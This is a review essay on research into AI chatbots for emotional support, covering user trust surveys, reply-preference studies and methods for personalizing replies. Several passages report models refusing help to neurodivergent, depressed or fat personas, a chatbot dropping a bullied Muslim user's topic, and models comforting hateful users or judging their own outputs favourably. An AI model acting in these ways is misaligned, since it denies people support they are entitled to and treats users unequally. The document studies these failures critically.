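Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, surveyed 4,641 people in the UK, the US and five countries in continental Europe in November 2025. They asked whether people had used an AI chatbot for emotional support, which they defined as managing stress, processing emotions or personal reflection. About 29% had. These users then rated how far they trusted the chatbot, including with private information, and how much they benefited from it. Age made the largest difference to who used one:

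| Age | Have used a chatbot for support | Users' trust (1 to 5) | Users' perceived benefits (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 58% | 3.55 | 3.89 |
| 25–34 | 63% | 3.87 | 4.07 |
| 35–44 | 45% | 3.86 | 4.03 |
| 45–54 | 26% | 3.69 | 3.97 |
| 55–64 | 14% | 3.67 | 3.88 |
| 65 or over | 7% | 3.59 | 3.82 |

People aged 25 to 34 were more than nine times as likely as people over 65 to use a chatbot for support, but among users the average trust scores of the age groups differ by only a third of a point. Only users rated trust, and users over 65 are unusual for their age, so these scores don't show how much older people in general trust chatbots. When the researchers held other characteristics constant, users over 65 gave the lowest ratings for trust, benefits and intention to use.

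Men and women were equally likely to be users (29% of each). Women's trust was slightly lower (3.74 compared with 3.81, or about a tenth of a standard deviation), and their ratings of the benefits did not differ from men's. This is roughly what Burleson and MacGeorge would have expected, and it doesn't support the idea that women want to talk about their problems and men don't.

The share of users ranged from 20% in France to 59% in the UK, with Spain at 49%, but the national samples had very different age profiles. People aged 25 to 34 made up 45% of the British sample and only 12% of the French one. Within that age group, 84% of the British and 53% of the French were users, a gap that is still large but proportionally much smaller than the overall one. Among people over 65, use was rare in both countries (one of 45 in the UK and 13 of 204 in France).

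British and American users also gave the highest ratings for trust and benefits, and Dutch users the lowest. After adjusting for age, education, religion and other characteristics, country accounted for only 4% to 6% of the remaining variation in ratings. The rest includes all other differences between people, so this result doesn't support Amat-Lefort and colleagues' conclusion that demographics explain most of the variation. They also suggest that English speakers may be more enthusiastic because chatbots work better in English. All seven countries are Western, so the survey can't test the theories about explicit and implicit support in East Asia.

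"User" is a loose category here. The researchers invited users to share their most recent request for emotional support, and 731 did, but only 37% of these messages were about mental wellbeing or relationships. Others were about physical health or productivity, and 29% were filler text, refusals or similar responses.

### How users judge a chatbot

In a second paper on the same survey, *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) examined what was associated with trust and use among the 1,343 users. The users had rated how much they agreed that their chatbot had various traits, such as understanding feelings, seeming human, adapting to them, keeping their information private or making biased assumptions.

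The researchers first ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. They had written separate statements for cognitive empathy, affective empathy and resemblance to a human, but left open whether users would experience these as separate qualities. All three sets fell into one group, which the researchers named "humanlikeness". They found this group in the ratings from a random half of the users, and it fitted the other half's ratings well.

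This resembles the pattern in SENSE-7, where users rated seven aspects of empathy almost as if they were one. A user's score for a chatbot's empathy may therefore partly measure how human the chatbot seems. Users may still be able to tell these qualities apart, because each person was rating a general impression of a chatbot, and a chatbot that shows understanding usually also sounds warm and human. In experiments by Rubin and colleagues, where replies emphasised either understanding or caring, the AI label affected the two differently.

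The next step was a structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions at once. The researchers chose the order of the links. They assumed that users' impressions of a chatbot affect their trust in it and the benefits they see, and that trust and benefits affect how much they use it. The model then estimates the strength of each link, holding the other impressions constant:

| Impression of the chatbot | Link to trust | Link to perceived benefits | Combined link to use |
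|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Personalization | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Bias | −0.11 | −0.30 | −0.18 |

These figures are in standard deviations. Trust had a link of 0.348 to use, and perceived benefits had one of 0.476. The last column comes from multiplying along each route and adding the results. For humanlikeness:

(0.153 × 0.348) + (0.263 × 0.476) ≈ 0.18

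If one user rates humanlikeness one standard deviation higher than another and their other impressions are the same, the model predicts that the first user's score for use will be 0.18 standard deviations higher. Privacy has by far the strongest link to trust, while humanlikeness matters more for perceived benefits.

The model can't establish that these impressions cause people to use chatbots, because everyone answered all the questions at one time. Using a chatbot often may instead lead people to trust it and find it more human. Use was also self-reported, so a user's mood or general attitude to AI could have raised or lowered all the scores together.

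### Differences in what goes with trust and use

Amat-Lefort and colleagues then fitted the model separately for different groups. The results by age attracted the boldest interpretation:

| Link | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35–44 | Aged 45 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness to trust | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Humanlikeness to perceived benefits | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Trust to use | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.17 (not significant) |
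| Perceived benefits to use | 0.74 | 0.35 | 1.18 |

These coefficients appear to be unstandardized, although the paper uses the usual symbol for standardized ones. An unstandardized coefficient is the number of points one score is predicted to rise when another rises by one point. Unlike a correlation, it can exceed 1, so a value of 1.18 is possible.

Users under 45 tended to trust a chatbot more if it was more humanlike, but older users did not. How much older users used the chatbot was very strongly linked to the benefits they saw in it, but not significantly linked to their trust in it. The researchers conclude that older adults "bypass" trust and use chatbots for practical reasons, such as round-the-clock availability.

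Humanlikeness is, if anything, more strongly linked to use among older users. Multiplying along both routes again gives a combined link of 0.16 for the youngest group, 0.22 for the middle group and 0.28 for the oldest. Among older users, the link exists almost entirely because those who find a chatbot more human also see more benefit in it.

The claim that they bypass trust is also shaky, because users who trusted their chatbot usually saw benefits in it too. Trust and benefits scored 0.80 on a statistic where 1 would mean that the two sets of statements measured the same thing. When two predictors overlap this much, their effects are hard to separate, and a model can greatly overestimate one and underestimate the other. Users without a college degree show the same lopsided pattern, with links to use of 1.22 for benefits and 0.08 for trust.

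The label "older adults" is misleading as well. More than half of the group were between 45 and 54, and only 71 of the 453 were over 65. Carstensen's theory is about people who feel their time is running out, which wouldn't describe most 50-year-olds.

Two of the ten links differed significantly between men and women. The link from privacy to trust was stronger for women (0.52, compared with 0.37 for men), and so was the link from humanlikeness to perceived benefits (0.23, compared with 0.11). One table in the paper lists 660 men and 681 women, and another lists the reverse. This is probably a mistake in the second table, but if the labels were also swapped in the analysis, both links would be stronger for men.

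The link between a chatbot's humanlikeness and users' trust was strongest in the UK and the US (0.30), weaker in France, Germany and the Netherlands (0.14), and not significant in Italy and Spain (0.04). Amat-Lefort and colleagues attribute this to national culture, since Britons and Americans score high on individualism and are relatively comfortable with uncertainty. But 82% of the British and American users were under 45, compared with 60% of the others, and the link appeared only among under-45s. The researchers compared groups on one characteristic at a time, so age could explain some of the apparent effect of country.

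Other regional differences are harder to attribute to age. Personalization was most strongly linked to trust in France, Germany and the Netherlands (0.47), and perceived bias was linked to lower trust only in Italy and Spain (−0.33). Groups of different social standing did not differ significantly in the overall test. The only individual difference that remained significant under a stricter test was that privacy was more strongly linked to trust among people who placed themselves low on the social ladder than among those in the middle.

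With ten links and five ways of grouping users, the researchers could make 130 comparisons between pairs of groups. By chance alone, six or seven of these would be significant at the usual 5% threshold. Their overall tests suggest that real differences exist for age, gender, region and education, but any single difference needs to be replicated before a developer relies on it.

None of these results shows what kind of reply a group wants. A woman who cares a great deal about privacy might want a sympathetic listener, a draft email or a list of employment lawyers. The privacy finding is a reason for developers to explain clearly how the chatbot handles personal information, but not to offer women more or less comfort than men.

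### Which replies different groups prefer

Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) studied preferences more directly in *Your Mileage May Vary*, analysing over 1,300 comparisons from an earlier project. Participants read two AI replies to a personal dilemma and chose the better one. In one dilemma, a relative asks for money when the person is already short of it. Nine models from 2023 and 2024 wrote the replies. Participants also gave their age, gender, country, education and use of AI, and filled in a questionnaire about their own empathy.

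Wang and colleagues ranked the models separately for each group of raters, by how often each model's replies beat those of one reference model. Some models did well with almost everyone, and Claude 3 Opus came first overall. Other models' ranks varied widely between groups. Qwen1.5-110B came third overall, but its rank differed by as many as seven places between British and American raters.

Preferences differed particularly clearly with the raters' own empathy. Llama 3 70B ranked fifth overall, but first or second among people who scored high on the empathy questionnaire. People who scored low ranked Qwen1.5-110B first or second. In their feedback, raters called Llama's replies emotionally intelligent 82% of the time, compared with 58% for Qwen's, while Qwen's more often suggested steps the person could take (61% compared with 53%). This suggests that more empathic people prefer validation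 and less empathic people prefer practical help.

Llama 3 70B also used fewer emotional words than any of the other models, so empathic raters can't have chosen it for its emotional vocabulary. They may have liked how much of a reply it spent explaining why the person's feelings made sense. That would be expected from Burleson's scale, which ranks explaining why someone has a feeling above naming it.

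The evidence for demographic differences is much weaker than the rankings suggest. Wang and colleagues give no effect sizes or significance tests for preferences, and a few votes can move a model several places when win rates are close. Only 26 raters were American. If all raters made about the same number of comparisons, the Americans judged each model about 20 times. A model with a true win rate of 50% could then easily score anywhere from 28% to 72% by chance, which could place it near the bottom or near the top of the ranking.

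The paper also says that British raters liked Llama more and Qwen less than American raters did because the British were more empathic, but the Americans scored higher on empathy in the paper's own table.

Among the raters, women scored higher than men on measures of their own cognitive empathy (3.00 compared with 2.87 out of 5) and affective empathy (3.18 compared with 2.97). These differences work out to about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, which is too small for a chatbot to choose a style by gender. Asking users a few questions about what they like in a reply would probably be more informative.

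SENSE-7 asked users about their own conversations with chatbots. Several older groups wanted more empathy than 18- to 25-year-olds did, but neither age nor gender had a significant main effect on final ratings.

### Adolescents

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested how humanlike young adolescents prefer a chatbot to sound. They recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. Each person read two conversations in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

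In the "relational" version, the chatbot talks like a devoted friend. It says that it hates what happened, that it cares and that it is always there to listen. In the "transparent" version, it says that AI doesn't experience feelings and mostly describes what students in general go through. Both versions encourage the student to talk to the group. Among those who preferred at least one of them, the answers were:

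| Preferred version | Adolescents, for themselves | Parents, for their child |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 67% | 53% |
| Transparent | 14% | 29% |
| Both equally | 19% | 18% |

Another 27 adolescents, nearly one in ten, didn't want to chat with either version. Preferences did not differ significantly by age, gender or the other demographic characteristics, although boys rated the relational chatbot slightly higher than girls did.

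Adolescents rated the relational chatbot as emotionally closer than the transparent one (3.62 out of 5, compared with 2.83) and more trustworthy (3.95 compared with 3.64). They also rated it as more helpful (4.29 compared with 3.88), but this difference wasn't statistically significant, so Kim and colleagues report that adolescents found the two equally helpful. That is poor evidence that the style made no difference to helpfulness, because the gap was wider than the one for trust.

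The experiment also doesn't show that teenagers object to honesty about what a chatbot is, because the transparent chatbot was stiff as well as candid. It referred to itself as "it" and cited research to a child who felt left out. A chatbot could say in plain, friendly words that it is an AI and still ask what happened, but neither version did.

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot were more anxious and had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one. The researchers take this as a warning that friend-like chatbots attract vulnerable children. But those who preferred the relational chatbot were about as anxious as children in general, averaging 51 on a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Those who preferred the transparent one, a group of only about 35, were less anxious than average, with a mean score of 45. Depressive symptoms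 didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

Both of those replies came from an AI. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg, 2026) compared AI replies with human ones. The researchers took questions that young Norwegians had sent to ung.no, a government advice service, and had GPT-4 answer them. Professionals at the service had already answered the same questions. In classrooms, 123 students aged 16 to 20 each rated both answers to two questions without knowing who had written which. Another 31 professionals who worked for the service did the same.

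The students rated ChatGPT's answers as more relevant. The paper's summary is inconsistent about usefulness, since it says both that ratings were similar and that students favoured ChatGPT. It reports no advantage for ChatGPT on validation. In their comments, students liked ChatGPT's clear, practical advice, while the professionals had no strong preference and often found the answers too detailed or lacking in empathy. The students apparently favoured ChatGPT for its practical support, which doesn't fit the idea that distressed teenagers mainly want warmth.

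Most of these students were girls, and the researchers left out questions about suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and sexual abuse to protect them. That exclusion may matter, because an earlier study described by Skjuve and colleagues found that young people's preferences depended on the topic. They rated advice from peers, adult mentors, therapists and AI, and tended to like the mentors' advice best and the AI's second. They preferred an adult mentor's advice about suicidal thoughts, and the AI's on less sensitive subjects.

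Interviews show that people of similar age can disagree widely. Sehgal, Kambhamettu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 278 students in India and interviewed 12 for *Exploring Socio-Cultural Challenges and Opportunities in Designing Mental Health Chatbots for Adolescents*. The researchers call the students adolescents, but survey respondents averaged 19 years old and all but one of the interviewees were 18 or over. A quarter of those surveyed had talked to a chatbot about personal problems, and 77% of that group had found it helpful.

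The interviewees tried a chatbot that acknowledged their feelings, asked one question at a time and made suggestions only once it understood the problem. Two 18-year-old women from the same country reacted differently. One liked being pushed to think about her situation before getting advice. The other found the questions stressful because they raised things she hadn't thought of. "I want to be heard, I want to be comforted," she said. A chatbot could not have used age, gender or country to tell the two women apart.

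A third interviewee suggested that the chatbot say it understood her concern and then ask whether she would rather change how she studied or talk about her feelings. A similar clarifying question suits an ambiguous complaint about a boss.

Some of what the students wanted depended on where they lived. In the survey, 42% worried about how others would react if they went to therapy, while only 11% said it would make them feel inadequate. Several interviewees wanted a chatbot that didn't ask for a name or phone number. One had searched online for help and found a helpline in California. These students needed privacy and local information, which a developer can provide to everyone in India without guessing how much sympathy each person wants.

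### Older adults

*Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on chatbots, voice assistants and animated characters, most of which predate modern LLMs. Older participants were generally slow to accept these systems. They worried about privacy, cost, stigma, unreliable information and becoming dependent on the technology, and they wanted natural conversation, personalization and full control. Many of the studies recruited mainly well-educated women, so other older people may have different concerns.

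People who want natural conversation don't necessarily want a chatbot that sounds human. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (Larubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025), a short paper that draws on earlier studies, reports that older adults liked assistants to learn their preferences when the subject was their health or memories. But they found a humanlike style inauthentic and uncanny in some settings, including mental health, and some found toy-like robots infantilizing. Most of the adolescents liked the relational chatbot, which called a schoolchild "super brave", but a chatbot could easily offend an 80-year-old widower by saying the same to him for phoning his daughter.

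This partly agrees with the survey results, in which humanlikeness wasn't associated with trust among users over 45. But the same users saw more benefit in chatbots that seemed more human. The two findings are compatible if older users value a system that can follow an ordinary conversation but dislike one that claims to have feelings. The survey can't test this because it combined empathy and resemblance to a human into one score.

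Control matters to older adults partly because others might overhear. Larubbio and colleagues note that some would like to ask an assistant about sex, drug use, isolation or dementia because they don't want to raise these subjects with relatives or doctors. They also want to stop it from repeating what they said in front of people they don't trust. Older people may worry about what their children will find out, much as adolescents fear that adults will pass on their secrets.

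### LGBTQ+ users

Minority stress theory suggests that LGBTQ+ users have particular reason to care whether a chatbot makes assumptions about them. Amat-Lefort and colleagues designed their bias questions to cover prejudiced assumptions about gender, sexual orientation, culture and religion. Users who perceived more bias saw fewer benefits and trusted the chatbot slightly less. But the survey didn't record sexual orientation, and only two of its 1,343 users described themselves as non-binary or chose "other", so the researchers couldn't compare LGBTQ+ users with anyone else. Wang and colleagues also excluded non-binary people from their comparisons, because they left out every group with fewer than ten raters.

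Users may have good reason to perceive bias. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a study of medical decisions in which language models referred LGBTQIA+ patients for mental health assessments too often. A chatbot with the same tendency might recommend a therapist to the man who lost a promotion after bringing his husband to the summer party. He might welcome that, but he had asked about an event at work, and the chatbot would be treating his reaction as the problem.

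## Adapting the reply to the user

A chatbot can judge what kind of reply a user wants by asking the user, reading the rest of the conversation, looking up earlier conversations, checking any style the user has set, or going by facts such as age, gender and country.

| Source | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| A question | An extra turn for someone who may be tired or upset | The user doesn't know yet, or gets the same question every evening |
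| The current conversation | None for the user | The chatbot reads too much into a weak signal |
| Earlier conversations | Private information in storage | The record is wrong, out of date or about somebody else |
| A style setting | Some effort to set up | The user chose it in a different mood |
| Demographic facts | Private information, given or guessed | The user isn't typical of the group |

A short question is usually worth the extra turn, but a long questionnaire may not be. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) describes an earlier study whose participants found it slow and unreliable to type in everything a chatbot needed to personalize its support.

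Style settings suit preferences that rarely change. Someone who finds "I'm so sorry" grating today will probably find it grating next month. But the same person may want advice one day and comfort the next, so their current message should override a saved preference for solutions.

Memory saves people from explaining themselves again, as the SENSE-7 participant with the dog found. Volpato and colleagues studied 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly, using two weeks of diaries, chat transcripts and interviews. The familiarity created by personalization was one reason participants trusted the chatbot. But the chatbots' personal, positive and persuasive language also seemed to make it harder for users to keep in mind that they were talking to a machine. Facts such as a sister's name are safer to store than preferences, because a note that the user "prefers comfort"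 may describe only one bad week.

### One sentence against a group average

We can use Bayes' rule to weigh a fact about someone's group against something they have just written. Suppose that everyone wants either advice or comfort, and that 60% of group A want advice but only 40% of group B do. These numbers are invented, and the gap is wider than the sex differences in what people want from friends would suggest. A user then writes, "I just need to tell someone." Suppose half of the people who want comfort would write this, but only a tenth of those who want advice. Someone who wants comfort is then five times as likely to write it as someone who wants advice.

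| Out of 1,000 people in each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Want advice | 600 | 400 |
| Want advice and write the sentence | 60 | 40 |
| Want comfort | 400 | 600 |
| Want comfort and write the sentence | 200 | 300 |
| Share of those who write it who want advice | 60/260 ≈ 23% | 40/340 ≈ 12% |

The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds of wanting advice after the sentence = odds before × (0.1 / 0.5)

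In group A, the odds fall from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 0.3, a probability of 0.3/1.3, or 23%. In group B, they fall from 0.67 to 0.13, a probability of 12%.

The sentence changes the best guess for group A from advice to comfort, while the best guess for group B remains comfort. It divides the odds that the user wants advice by 5, whereas learning that the user belongs to group B instead of A divides them by only 2.25. A second, equally informative sentence, independent of the first, would lower the probability that the user wants advice to 6% in group A and 3% in group B.

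A vaguer sentence might be only one and a half times as likely to come from someone who wants comfort as from someone who wants advice. The probability of wanting advice would then be 50% in group A and 31% in group B, and the user's group would be stronger evidence than the sentence. Many real signals, such as how emotionally someone describes a problem, are weak. The answer to a direct question is much stronger evidence. If people answer "Do you want advice?" accurately 19 times out of 20, someone who says yes has a 97% chance of wanting it in group A and a 93% chance in group B.

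Group membership can still change a close decision. Suppose a wrong guess annoys people five times as much as a question does. The chatbot should then ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 20%. If two users both typed "I just need to tell someone", it would ask the one from group A (23% chance of being wrong) and comfort the one from group B (12%) without asking. The benefit would be tiny, because guessing in group A would cause on average only 15% more annoyance than asking. A developer could reasonably give up that benefit and treat both users alike. In practice, the developer also wouldn't know the 60% and 40% figures, because surveys of chatbot users haven't measured how many people in each group want advice.

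### What models do with a description of the user

Developers can write a persona into a model's instructions. This short description of the user may include age, gender, culture or personal history. *The Illusion of Empathy?* (Cuadra, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how such facts affect replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by sending the same messages under 65 identities, including "poor", "Muslim" and "xenophobic". In one message, the user has health problems and worries about how other people will react. GPT-4 gave a neurotypical user a 222-word answer with six practical steps, but told neurodivergent, depressed and fat users that it was "unable to provide the help that you need".

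When the researchers told the two models to be empathic, both often comforted people with hateful views, such as a self-described Nazi, without criticising those views. Without that instruction, the models almost always condemned the views. Each identity got only one reply per setting, so a single refusal could be due to chance. Both models are also long out of date.

Refusals of this kind can come from well-meant rules. Microsoft designed Zo, a chatbot it discontinued in the US in 2019, to avoid controversial subjects. When a user wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied with sympathy and asked what had happened. When the user added "for being Muslim", Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion.

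Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, ran a much larger test. They combined eight cultures, four genders and six age bands, and allowed each category to stay blank, which gives 9 × 5 × 7 = 315 personas. Four models then responded to 300 short accounts of emotional events from an international survey. For each account, a model named the emotion and separately wrote a reply. The researchers defined the effect of an attribute as:

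τ(a) = E[Y(s, a) − Y(s, ∅)]

Here s is an account, a is an attribute such as "55+", ∅ is an empty persona, Y is a score and E is the average over all accounts. To measure the effect of the same attribute in combination with others, they compared fuller personas with and without it:

τ(a) = E[Y(s, a, other attributes) − Y(s, other attributes)]

Some of the largest effects were on EPITOME's score (0 to 2) for explorations, or attempts to find out more:

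| Model | Confucian culture, alone | Confucian culture, combined | Aged 55+, alone | Aged 55+, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.21 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.84 | −0.43 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.71 | −0.46 | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.23 | −0.42 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

All four models explored less with users from Confucian cultures, a category that includes China, Japan and South Korea. Scores for emotional reactions, or warmth, also fell, by 0.10 to 0.56 when culture was the only attribute and by 0.04 to 0.46 when it was combined with others. Being over 55 changed warmth very little, and its effect on exploration almost disappeared when age was combined with other attributes.

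Part of this shrinkage probably comes from the baseline. An attribute tested alone is compared with no persona, so the result mixes the effect of that attribute with the effect of having any description. In Gemini, every age band and every gender raised the exploration score on its own, by 0.17 to 0.34. In the combined test, both sides of the comparison usually contain a description, so that general boost mostly cancels out. This would also explain why Gemini's drop for Confucian cultures grows in the combined test, since the boost would hide part of the drop when culture appears alone.

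The names of the measures are misleading. Malik and colleagues use "affective empathy" to mean the ability to name the user's emotion, which most psychologists would count as part of cognitive empathy. Their "cognitive empathy" is the EPITOME score, which includes warmth. The emotional shifts are small. A Confucian persona on its own lowered the anger in the model's chosen word by 0.006 to 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The paper's main text gives about 0.40, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.) The shifts also have little basis in the Gallup poll data that the researchers used for comparison, in which people in Confucian countries reported as much anger as people in Catholic Europe.

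The reply scores have further problems. Human experts agree poorly on one of EPITOME's three parts, and here an automatic detector scored all three. When Cuadra and colleagues used such a detector, it gave full marks for emotional reactions to every GPT reply that contained "I'm sorry", including 61 nearly identical refusals to help with a single post. A lower exploration score may not mean a worse reply, since some people would rather not answer questions about their feelings. Malik and colleagues also told the models to base their replies on the user's identity, so their experiment shows how models change a reply when told to do so, but no users judged whether the changed replies were worse.

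### Tests with right answers

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used tests with answers that experts had agreed on, so it could distinguish worse answers from merely different ones. The researchers removed nine questions whose answers might reasonably depend on someone's background. One question describes Kevin, who unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and asks what he most likely feels. The right answer is joy. The researchers placed a profile of the user, who isn't Kevin, in the memory of 15 models. Each of the 30 profiles had an advantaged version, with money and useful connections, and a disadvantaged one.

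The profile should have made no difference to the 33 remaining questions, but it significantly changed the accuracy of 11 models, mostly for the worse. Five of the 15 show the range:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
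| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Several of the strongest models did better for advantaged users, by about three to five points. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.2, having any profile in memory lowered scores by far more than the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users. The researchers found from the models' written reasoning that most gave too much weight to facts about the user, even though the question was about someone else. The test doesn't show whether a profile helps when the question is about the user's own feelings, which is when a developer would want to use one.

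In a second test, three models chose advice for users who described their own problems. Claude 3.7 did significantly worse for women and non-binary people than for men, while a small Qwen model did better for women and non-binary people than for men. Because the direction of the bias varies between models, a developer can't assume that a bias in one will appear in another.

Fang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with training. They paired general questions with random personas and had a model write several answers to each, some after a reminder to check whether the persona was relevant. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer in each pair over the other. The preferred answers were correct and noted that the persona didn't matter. After training on 500 examples, a small Gemma model's accuracy on the emotion test rose from 53.3% to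 63.7%. Its 5.5-point gap in favour of advantaged users became a 2.3-point gap in favour of disadvantaged ones. Its score for following instructions fell by about four points, perhaps because it had learned to ignore some context and sometimes ignored parts it needed.

An audit of longer conversations is harder to interpret. *Evaluating Supportive LLM Behavior Over Multiple Turns across Demographics* (Star, 2026) turned 172 Reddit posts into simulated chats. The model's tone matched the user's in 80.6% of chats based on posts from a forum for mothers, but in only 45.7% of those from a forum for fathers. An automatic empathy score, however, differed by at most 0.04 (out of 1) between any two of the five groups. Tone matching is a doubtful sign of support, because a calm reply to a despairing message counts as a mismatch.

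### Rewarding replies that suit one person

A chatbot with a memory can adapt to an individual instead of a group. In *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this with a reinforcement learning method called PereGRM. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a message, receives a score for each (the reward), and becomes more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones.

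The researchers started with 90,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot and selected 2,780 users with about four recorded memories each. A language model inferred each user's personality from the memories, then wrote messages that the user might send. For one shy user, it wrote a message asking how to share new music with friends without seeming too eager.

An LLM judge scores each reply to such a message. It sees the user's memories and inferred personality as well as the situation, and answers three questions based on Barrett-Lennard's empathy cycle:

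| Score | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|
| Resonation | Does the reply grasp what this user feels and needs, given their history? |
| Expression | Does it show this in a way that suits this user? |
| Reception | Would this user feel supported by it? |

Before giving each score, the judge writes its own criteria for that user. For the shy music fan, it might look for a suggestion that involves no big announcement. A fourth score, called bystander, covers coherence and relevance and doesn't depend on who the user is. With all four scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is:

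reward = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception) + 0.5 × (bystander − 1)

The first part is a harmonic mean, so a single low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. A reply with 0.9 for resonation, 0.9 for expression and 0.3 for reception gets 0.54 instead of 0.70. A bystander score of 0.8 then lowers the result by another 0.1. In the best version of the method, the judge does all this eight times for each reply, with new criteria each time, and PereGRM averages the results. That takes 24 judgements per reply for the three personal scores alone.

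Training raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 3.73 to 4.53 out of 5. Scores from a second judge, not used in training, were lower but also rose, from 2.86 to 3.58. An existing method for training models to personalize their replies had already reached 4.41 with the first judge and 3.43 with the second, so PereGRM's contribution was modest. Giving the untrained model the user's memories slightly lowered its scores.

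The researchers then changed the memories available to the trained model. Its average score was 4.20 with no memories, 4.34 with the user's own and 3.47 with another user's. Given that gain of 0.14 points and loss of 0.73, memories would have to belong to the right person about 84% of the time before using them was better than ignoring them. Most memory errors are less serious than a complete mix-up, but the benefit of correct memories is probably also smaller than measured, because the judge's criteria rewarded replies for using them.

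It isn't clear that real users would notice the improvement. Three trained people scored 30 of the replies, and their scores correlated with each other at only .12. The two LLM judges' scores correlated with the human scores at .38 and .49. Zheng and colleagues call this reasonable, but with 30 cases the first judge's true correlation could be close to zero. None of these raters was the user, so the reception score is a third party's guess at how empathetic the user would find the reply. The user's message was also invented, and a model inferred the user's personality from about four facts.

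### Using a person's old posts

*MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) adapts replies without further training. To reply to a distressed post on Reddit, the system searches the person's posts from the previous year for those closest in meaning. It uses these to write a case formulation, the kind of summary a therapist might make to connect a client's current problem with their history. The summary describes the person, the underlying concern, relevant past events and the tone the reply should take.

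The system then drafts a reply and passes it to three critics, each a language model with instructions based on a different school of counselling. One looks for unhelpful patterns of thought, one for acceptance of the person's feelings and one for practical steps. The system selects at most two of their suggestions, revises the draft and repeats the cycle. In 63% of comparisons, an LLM judge preferred this version to one that applied every suggestion.

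Han and colleagues asked 50 people to rate replies to their own posts, so this is one of the few tests of adaptation in which the recipients were the judges. Five raters with graduate training in psychology also scored replies. All four systems used the same underlying model:

| System | Uses old posts | Recipients' average (1 to 5) | Recipients' score for personalization | Experts' average (1 to 5) |
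|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindTailor | Yes | 3.72 | 3.70 | 3.81 |
| ES-VR, which reinforces the person's positive values | No | 3.50 | 3.46 | 3.57 |
| MentalAgora, in which several counsellor models debate | No | 3.42 | 3.40 | 3.58 |
| A simple instruction to personalize | Yes | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.31 |

MindTailor ranked first, and the simple instruction ranked last despite having access to the same posts. It scored lower for personalization than the two systems without access to them. Together with the drop that Zheng and colleagues found when they gave an untrained model memories, this suggests that information about a user helps only when the system uses it well. MindTailor's lead was uneven. Recipients scored it only 0.18 points above ES-VR for empathy, which could easily be chance with 50 people, and experts found MentalAgora more helpful (4.03 compared with 3.73).

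When the researchers replaced a person's old posts with posts from people with very different case formulations, an LLM judge preferred the reply based on the real posts 78% of the time. This shows that the posts affect the reply and that a stranger's posts make it worse, but it is weaker evidence that the right posts make it better. When the researchers removed only the section on past events from the case formulation, the full version won 53% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance, although the other sections also drew on the old posts.

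### Testing with simulated users

Recruiting real users for every new version of a chatbot is slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model play the user. For *EmoHarbor*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built profiles of 100 such users from real people's questionnaire answers, with additions by language models. Each profile gives the user's age, job, personality, way of speaking, problem and goal.

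Three models share the role of the simulated user. After each reply from the chatbot, the "thinker" writes down what the user now thinks, feels and wants. The "talker" turns these notes into the user's next message, which is all the chatbot sees. The conversation can last up to 15 turns, though the simulated user can leave early. The "evaluator" then reads the conversation and the thinker's notes, and scores the chatbot from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as empathy, problem resolution and whether it adapted its strategy.

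Among the 20 models tested, GPT-4o scored 3.70 for empathy but 2.79 for the appropriateness of its responses. SoulChat2.0, a small model trained for empathetic conversation, averaged only 1.73 over all ten scores. Ye and colleagues conclude that models consistently fail to tailor their support, but this overstates their results because the best models scored close to 4 on adaptation. Qwen3-235B had the highest overall score, 4.13, but it was also the evaluator. The researchers suggest that it benefited from its training in Chinese, the main language of the test, but it may also have given its own style higher scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 0.01 points behind, so the order of the top two means little.

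To check the evaluator, 50 real people talked to five chatbots and rated 183 conversations. When Qwen3-235B was given only the conversation, its scores for the appropriateness of the responses had a correlation of .28 with people's ratings. Adding each person's profile and simulated thoughts raised this to .44, and raised the correlation for adaptation from .22 to .46. A correlation of .44 still leaves about four-fifths of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. Because the conversations were with real people, the check also doesn't show whether a simulated user would have said the same things or left at the same point.

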